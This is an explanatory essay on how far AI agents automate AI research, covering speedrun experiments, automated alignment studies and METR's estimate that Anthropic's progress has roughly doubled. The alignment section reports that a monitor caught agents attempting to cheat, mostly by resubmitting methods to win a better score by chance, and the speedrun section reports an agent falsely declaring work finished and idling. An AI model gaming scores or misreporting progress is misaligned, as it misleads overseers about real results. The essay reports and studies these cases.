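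Karpathy then ran the agent for two days on a 12-layer version of his nanochat program. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the gains added up and carried over to a 24-layer version. The time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Testing the changes on the larger model was a useful check because many improvements to small models disappear in larger ones, but Fortune (2026) notes that the larger model was "still fairly small".

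Some of the 20 changes corrected oversights in a program that Karpathy had already tuned carefully. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing multiplier in the attention calculation and a group of parameters that lacked regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely.

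For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun. Training time fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He said on Hacker News that the agent mostly tuned settings but also wrote code for new parts of the architecture, some of which helped. He named the smear gate, which mixes some information from the previous token into each token, and the backout connection, which lets the model remove part of an earlier layer's output before it makes a prediction. Both were new to nanochat, but the speedrunners had already used them.

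This is automated research within a narrow task. The agent proposed changes, tested them and applied the rule for which ones to keep. Karpathy wrote the starting program, chose how to score the results and told the agent where to find ideas. The speedrunners supplied the two architectural changes. Without the agent, Karpathy could have copied those two changes himself, as he had with earlier speedrun improvements, but he would have been less likely to test 700 changes in two days.

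The two rounds together made training 1.22 times as fast. If efficiency triples each year, that equals about 67 days of progress, compared with three days for AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training. But large teams had already optimised Gemini's code, so the same effort would probably find much less there than in a small open project. METR (2026) also warns that such contributions are difficult to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes. The number of other users who ran an agent for two days without finding a useful improvement is unknown.

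### From copying human records to rediscovering them

A year earlier, agents struggled even to copy known improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turned the records of the NanoGPT speedrun into 19 tasks. In each, the agent received the program behind one record and had to match the speed of the next. Some agents also received hints, which ranged from pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) to a description in the style of a research paper. Even with detailed hints, the best agents reproduced less than half of the human contestants' time savings. Some records relied on FlexAttention, a tool too new for the models to have learned about in training.

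By May 2026, agents could set records on the speedrun's optimizer track. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how much they still relied on people. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using around 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. In one phase, the company told them to test only ideas that passed a novelty check, and none of those ideas improved on the baseline. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Claude Code repeatedly declared the work finished and waited for instructions, and in its first session it sat idle for about 22 hours. One restart happened to help because the agent then downloaded the latest human submissions and found Contra-Muon, a Muon variant that became part of its record.

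For its August runs, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access. GPT-5.5, which had got down to 2,950 training steps in May with access to other people's submissions, now reached 3,234, barely better than the starting program's 3,290. The August run was much shorter, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but access to human submissions probably contributed a lot to the May result. Claude Fable 5, also working offline, did far better than GPT-5.5, closing 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human record in almost nine days. It could have learned about similar methods in training, so this was mostly rediscovery. Still, newer models seem to need much less help from new human submissions.

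The models mostly found similar ideas and differed more in how they tested them. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad run, even though the result could have been chance. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful change because of bugs in its own code. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments, returned to ideas they had rejected, and removed components that had stopped helping. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together. In Owen and Bye's experiment, choosing what to keep was the agents' worst skill. The best agents now do it fairly well when the score is fixed and they have the resources to repeat a test.

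### Anthropic's training-code task

The largest published speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

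Anthropic says in a footnote that the 52-fold speed-up does not mean it can train its models 52 times as fast, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. According to Prime Intellect, the test also runs on ordinary processors rather than the GPUs that developers use for large models. The result also does not show that Claude can do more in one session than the entire human speedrun community, which achieved a 35-fold speed-up.

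Comparing the models with each other is more informative than comparing them with people, because the models all started from the same code. Within a year, they improved greatly at rewriting a program to run faster. Anthropic does not report how long Claude worked on the task, or what a person could achieve in a week. But four to eight hours is a reasonable time to spend on such a job, and Mythos Preview's result is far beyond what a skilled person achieves in that time.

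### Two questions from unpublished papers

All these agents had a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when there is no such number. They obtained the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build a detector that warns users when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the new data differ from the old. The detector had to work without knowing the correct predictions.

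An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 for model calls, further credits for GPUs, and full web access. Its task was to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed its papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("Strong Reject").

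The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault for them. Nine of the 11 people who collaborated with Kirgis and colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled Kirgis and colleagues' own early ideas.

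The agents then gave up on good ideas too quickly. The one working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The one working on the detector tried six approaches in small experiments and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours still left. It then wrote a paper arguing that information from inside the model could not help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

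Both agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and the main reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that human experts made later, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

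Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether their set-up was to blame. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. It improved on the earlier attempt by testing its method on a real dataset whose distribution had shifted, but it again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the drafts, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. But the drafts' faults were basic, and the AI reviewers, who had no stake in either question, found many of the same ones. The team could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic limits its abilities in frontier AI research. The results are good evidence about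 Opus 4.8 in mid-2026 and weaker evidence about models released since.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic has reported much better results from automated research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In a project from April 2026, agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers they could close. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

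*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and shared the result with the others. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmark questions, and a separate AI monitor checked their code for both.

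Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

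The agents improved all ten behaviours. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Overfitting to the known benchmarks therefore cannot explain the whole gain.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents could try again after every score.

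The agents' best score is the highest of about 150, so it partly reflects luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With four equally good human ideas, roughly the number per behaviour, the best would score only one standard deviation above. The fair conclusion is that an agent that can run many experiments does better than a person who can run none. This matters in practice because the agent's model use costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

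The agents took most of their ideas from published research. For flattery, 98% of their methods built on one known approach, training the model on example answers that don't give in to the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups performed about equally well. The agents therefore didn't need a researcher to choose their direction, but every run began with a survey of published research. When the team removed that survey in a test on flattery, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they did only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance.

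The monitor detected 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method.

In a further experiment, which came closer to AI improving its own successor, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, this version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its data, so 65% may overstate how well its method works. The experiment also improved the model's behaviour, not its capabilities, and covered only these ten behaviours.

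### Why the same model succeeded and failed

The agents that improved all ten behaviours and the agents whose papers the experts rejected both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the underlying model cannot explain the difference in their results. The software around the model differed, but the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this was not the main reason. The two groups' tasks differed much more than their software did.

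| Experiment | Goal | Cost of scoring one attempt | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Lower loss | Five minutes on one GPU | Loss on unseen text |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Faster code that still works | One timed run | Timer and correctness checks |
| Chen and colleagues | Better scores on three to five benchmarks | About 30 minutes of training, plus the benchmarks | Automatic evaluator |
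| Kirgis and colleagues | A paper that answers the question | Days of an expert's time | Authors of the original papers |

The detector question shows why a well-specified goal matters. A detector's accuracy is easy to measure once somebody has chosen the test data. The agent mostly chose real tables with artificial changes, and its final method scored 0.76 on them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real changes, the score dropped to 0.60. For the ten behaviours, people had already chosen and carefully validated the benchmarks. The agent might have done well on the detector question if people had prepared its test data in the same way, but choosing that data was a large part of the research.

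Because each attempt was easy to score, the agents working on the ten behaviours could succeed despite well over a hundred poor choices, as long as a few worked. The agents writing papers received only one expert assessment, at the end. AI reviews were easy enough to get along the way, but they were too lenient, and the agents failed to make good use of them. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

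Somebody also has to decide whether a finding matters. A lower loss or a safer answer counts as progress because people decided in advance that it would. A result about how personality traits work can be correct but not worth knowing, and only someone who understands the field can tell. Replacing that person with an AI judge is risky. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when research is hard to check, its results can look convincing while containing systematic errors that both people and AI systems miss.

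No experiment has yet varied these conditions separately, so their relative importance is unknown. A good test would give the same agents the detector question twice, once in its original form and once with a fixed test set.

How much this limits automated research depends on what AI research mostly consists of. Anthropic argues that big new ideas are years apart, that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this work well. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. The two kinds of work are also hard to separate, because some of the largest past gains came from research with a clear score to improve. The Chinchilla study, for example, found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. An agent could pursue that goal today, but not with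 five-minute runs, since OpenAI's researchers had already reached the wrong answer to the same question by relying on small models.

Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem in their field. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing one fix could then require many long runs, so an automated researcher could no longer try hundreds of ideas.

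## Anthropic: how much of its faster progress is due to AI

An agent can do well on a task that people set up for it without making a whole company progress faster. Anthropic is the best place to look for a company-wide effect, because it let researchers from METR study its internal data for eleven weeks. In November 2026, they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If they are right, AI accounts for less than half of the company's current pace.

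### What the company's own figures count

Anthropic's figures mostly measure how much work its Claude models do, and only indirectly how fast the models improve. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Each engineer was also merging about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

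Together, the two figures suggest that Claude's code mostly added to what engineers already wrote. If the total has grown eightfold and Claude writes 80% of it, people write 1.6 times as much as they used to; if Claude's share is nearer 88%, they write about the same amount as before. The extra code is probably worth less on average, because engineers can now ask for scripts that nobody would previously have had time to write. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that coding is only part of the job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. He still infers that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, assuming each line is as good and concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagree.

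Neither figure shows who decided what to build, but Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer because it rates how independently Claude does each kind of research work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but had not reached AL5 in any area.

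At AL4 a person still sets the task and oversees the result, so "leads" can describe either AI-assisted research or automated research within a narrow task. The rise from 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the underlying change. If many kinds of work were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have brought them all to AL4 by August.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A generous AI judge would inflate the 26%, but the rise since February would still be informative if the same judge applied the same standard in both months.

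Staff give much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model in October said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the poll answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's speed.

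People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In a separate survey about AI tools, METR (2026) found that the median participant claimed to work three times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Even those value estimates may be too high. Someone who can make a chart in two minutes instead of an hour may make ten charts when only the first is useful.

### METR's earlier complaints

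In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

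METR's other main complaint was that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. A company can therefore be far from recursive self-improvement and still progress much faster because of AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

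Benzinga (2026) reported that in the next risk report, in August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The company had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the August report, which METR also read, put the central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public report's "less than two" was correct, but few readers would have guessed from it that the number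 was so close to two.

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

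### Eleven weeks with internal data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside study of whether AI speeds up a leading developer. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

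The evidence covered far more than benchmark scores. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list, which includes:

- benchmark results for unreleased models
- training compute in each of the main areas of work
- historical data on the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning
- headcount, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- spending on running AI agents
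- surveys of staff, broken down by team
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and the interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of successive models lie roughly on a straight line if capability rises steadily, and the line gets steeper if progress accelerates.

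METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since around October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years.

The confidence interval reflects the uncertainty in only one way of fitting the data. When METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is "around twice" the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval and allows for doubts that the interval cannot include, such as whether the index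 measures the right abilities.

The result also surprised METR. Its researchers had expected each further improvement to take more effort than the last, and they knew that past progress had depended on growing computing power. A clear acceleration would therefore need a remarkable increase in something else. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These prior expectations make it less likely that METR simply found what it was looking for, although its team still disagrees about how to interpret the evidence.

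### Why METR gives AI most of the credit

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, which helps explain why they improve but does not by itself explain why they improve faster than before. If training compute grows fourfold every year, for example, it adds about the same number of points to the index each year. For compute to speed up progress, it would have to start growing more than fourfold a year. METR saw the company's figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

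That answers only part of the sceptics' argument that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. The spending also pays for chips that serve customers and run agents and experiments. More compute for experiments could speed up progress even if training compute grew no faster than before. Its effect would also be hard to separate from that of AI, because agents that can prepare hundreds of experiments are much more useful to a company with the chips to run them.

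METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number, so there is much less public evidence for it than for the acceleration itself. Rodriguez sets out the remaining reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and researchers in several parts of the company say AI has greatly sped up their work. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez says none of them explains why it has lasted.

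The match in timing suggests that AI contributed to Anthropic's faster progress, but companies change many things in the same month. AI's growing role is better evidence. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 but that AI's contribution has increased since then, which is consistent with the rise in the R&D Automation Index from February to August.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In this account, people had the ideas, Claude tested them, and people chose which to pursue. Others at the company also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

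Under the definitions in the first section, most of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI therefore comes from AI-assisted research. This research is also in-house iteration, with far more trials per researcher. Testing ten ideas instead of two can make a company progress much faster even if the AI produces no good ideas.

### From the acceleration to the current pace

METR's 80% is a share of the increase, and headlines can easily turn it into a share of all progress. Set the earlier pace at 1 and the current pace at 1.9. The increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI's share of the current pace is then

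0.72 / 1.9 ≈ 38%

The other 62% is the original pace of 1 plus the remaining 0.18 of the increase. It comes from people's ideas and judgement, better data, growing compute and whatever else changed in late 2025.

If g is the current pace relative to the old one and s is the share of the increase due to AI, then AI accounts for s(g − 1)/g of the current pace. The table applies this formula to the range of speeds METR considers believable and to the estimate of 1.4 from some other analyses.

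| Current pace relative to the old pace | AI causes 50% of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12% | 18% | 23% |
| 1.4 | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| 1.9 | 24% | 38% | 47% |
| 3.0 | 33% | 53% | 67% |

AI accounts for more than half of the current pace only if the acceleration is near the top of METR's range. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for less than half of the pace even if it had caused the entire increase.

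The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace. This is not quite true, because Anthropic's engineers had Claude Code from February 2025. If AI already accounted for a tenth of the old pace, its share of the current pace rises from 38% to 43%.

It also assumes that the old sources of progress still contribute as much as before. If good ideas are becoming harder to find, people working without AI might now progress at only 0.8 of their earlier pace. AI would then account for 0.92 of the 1.9, or 48%. AI's share could also be lower, because Anthropic has hired more people, and their work may have added more than the 0.18 that this calculation leaves for all other new causes.

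A more basic difficulty is that people and AI work together. On these numbers, Anthropic's pace would fall from 1.9 to 1.18 without AI. But AI working without people would probably make very little progress, rather than the remaining 0.72, since people still choose the goals and judge the results. The 38% therefore measures how much progress Anthropic would lose without AI, not how much AI could make alone.

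AI's share of the company's total progress is smaller still. From October 2023 to October 2026, Anthropic made about 3.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace, and AI accounts for 0.72 of those years, or 18%. Even this may be too high, because it applies METR's 80% to the whole last year, and METR thinks AI was responsible for less of the acceleration at the start of that year. AI is probably the main reason Claude is now improving faster, but people did most of the work that brought it to its present level.

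### A steeper line or a single jump

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report published with the model on 22 September, found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7, and METR then estimated 1.9.

| Source of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
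| Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models including new unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The estimates of 1.5 and 1.9 do not contradict each other, since the first is a minimum and lies at the edge of METR's confidence interval. Most of the difference comes from which models were included. METR's data contained three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Model 4 could have contributed little or nothing to a document published on 22 September. According to Infobae, METR attributes the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 to its adding data from newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

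A few months of extra data can matter this much because a one-off jump looks very like a doubling of the pace at first. Anthropic had estimated its earlier pace at about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that trend line. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, a model six months later should have scored 6.8 points above the line, so Mythos Preview fits a doubling quite well, but it fits a one-off jump equally well. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only 1.0 point above the line, which gave sceptics a reason to prefer the jump as an explanation.

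If there was a single jump, the best models should stay about 5.8 points above the old trend, but if the pace has doubled, they should be about 13.6 points above it by October 2026. Thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could still believe in a jump at Mythos, but says that the unreleased models rule it out.

The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and he argues that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. According to Rodriguez, allowing for that gain reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. Ord's objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company's compute can grow at a constant average rate but in large, irregular steps. A large step early in a short period makes the fitted line steeper.

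Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but it does not settle the dispute over the scores, and outsiders cannot examine the redacted evidence. Scores from the next few Claude models would be a better test, because if Ord is right, Anthropic's progress should slow to roughly its old rate until the next large increase in scale.

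### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

METR lists a slow baseline among the ways it may have overestimated the acceleration. There are reasons to think Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was slower than normal, which would make it easier for the company to double its pace.

When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could happen if, for example, Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year while its competitors gained 14, and it now gains 19. Its pace would be 1.9 times its own earlier pace but only about 1.4 times theirs. Part of its acceleration would then be catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

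METR also suggests that competitors may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, which would raise their scores without a matching rise in ability. Anthropic's earlier progress would then look slow only by comparison with inflated scores. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the slow-start objection with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it. His check makes a slow start less likely to explain the whole acceleration. The 1.4 figure is still better for the field as a whole, because METR studied only one company.

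### Abilities that the index may miss

The AECI consists of tasks with checkable answers. Agents do their best research on such tasks, and reinforcement learning also needs a score that a computer can calculate. Anthropic may therefore have become much faster at improving abilities that it can measure, and only a little faster at improving the rest. METR restricts its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks" for this reason.

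The index could also understate progress. METR says that it has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. In mathematics, for example, scores have not accelerated much, yet AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. A benchmark of problems with known answers cannot easily measure that change.

Both errors affect estimates of the size of the acceleration and of how much of it to credit to AI. If agents mostly help with work that has a clear score, an index of scored tasks will measure AI's contribution where it is largest. For less well-defined abilities, both the acceleration and AI's share of it could be smaller.

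### Other causes in late 2025

People can also speed up progress by devising new methods. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken the acceleration for an effect of automated research.

Reasoning models are unlikely to also explain the newer acceleration. METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so the old pace already includes most of the gains from the first reasoning models. But Anthropic could have found another valuable method in late 2025, and METR believes that causes other than AI were important then.

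A discovery usually brings a large gain at first and smaller ones later. If a single discovery had caused most of the acceleration, the pace should have begun to fall back during 2026 unless further discoveries followed. AI could have helped produce those further discoveries, and then it would make little sense to ask whether the pace came from AI or from new methods. Dividing the credit requires knowing who proposed each important change and whether people could have tested it as quickly by hand. METR saw data on which employees had contributed to which advances, but the public has not.

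### Redacted evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who could read it might reach a different conclusion.

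METR's judgement deserves some weight because it took no payment, had publicly criticised Anthropic six months earlier, and had not expected to find an acceleration. But Anthropic's staff collected much of the data and helped to analyse it, and they know far more about the company than a few visitors can learn in eleven weeks. METR says its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detail. It saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident of this.

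ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He explained that the redacted information is commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

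If McCandlish's second reason is right and publishing Anthropic's methods would speed up its competitors, then sharing still works much as Donoho described, and secrecy at the leading companies is holding back everyone else. McCandlish has an obvious interest in saying so, but the earlier spread of reasoning methods after DeepSeek's paper makes it believable.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, it intends to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all AI development inside the company. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, on her reading of the policy and the November assessment, Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

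Which comparison the policy requires matters more than the gap between 1.9 and two. If the policy compares total progress with the past, METR's estimate puts the company almost exactly at the threshold of two. The August report, as Benzinga described it, instead compared the pace with what it would be without AI. On METR's central figures, that ratio is 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one for that ratio to reach two.

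McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the policy. The company partly addressed this in a filing for its stock-market launch. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in the filing that it has crossed its line, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It says it is evaluating the implications but does not announce a response.

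## OpenAI and Google: what their own figures show

METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so most of what outsiders know about AI's role in research at OpenAI and Google comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI publishes far more than Google. Its reports of September and November 2026 describe how much work researchers give to agents, how often the agents succeed, and who had the main ideas behind two recent models.

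### The automated research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an AI assistant at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had its "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that completes clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days.

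The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. A system that finishes one three-day task in five, after several corrections, could arguably qualify. The definition also describes AI-assisted research, because the system works "under human direction". People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

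Many of the published figures measure how much researchers use agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent workday. Before June, the ratio was below one. The cost of this use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, has risen steeply since.

| Researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
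| Median user, per day | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile, per day | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January it was mostly code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were producing more of every type, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. Volume is a poor guide to importance, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the project's code may take thousands of lines. It is more telling that researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in a main internal channel, and that one support team has stopped holding office hours because so few people came.

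OpenAI researchers who run experiments were each running more of them in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. For at least one week that month, the company seems to have been shorter of chips than of experiments to run. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers used chips for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other experiments waiting.

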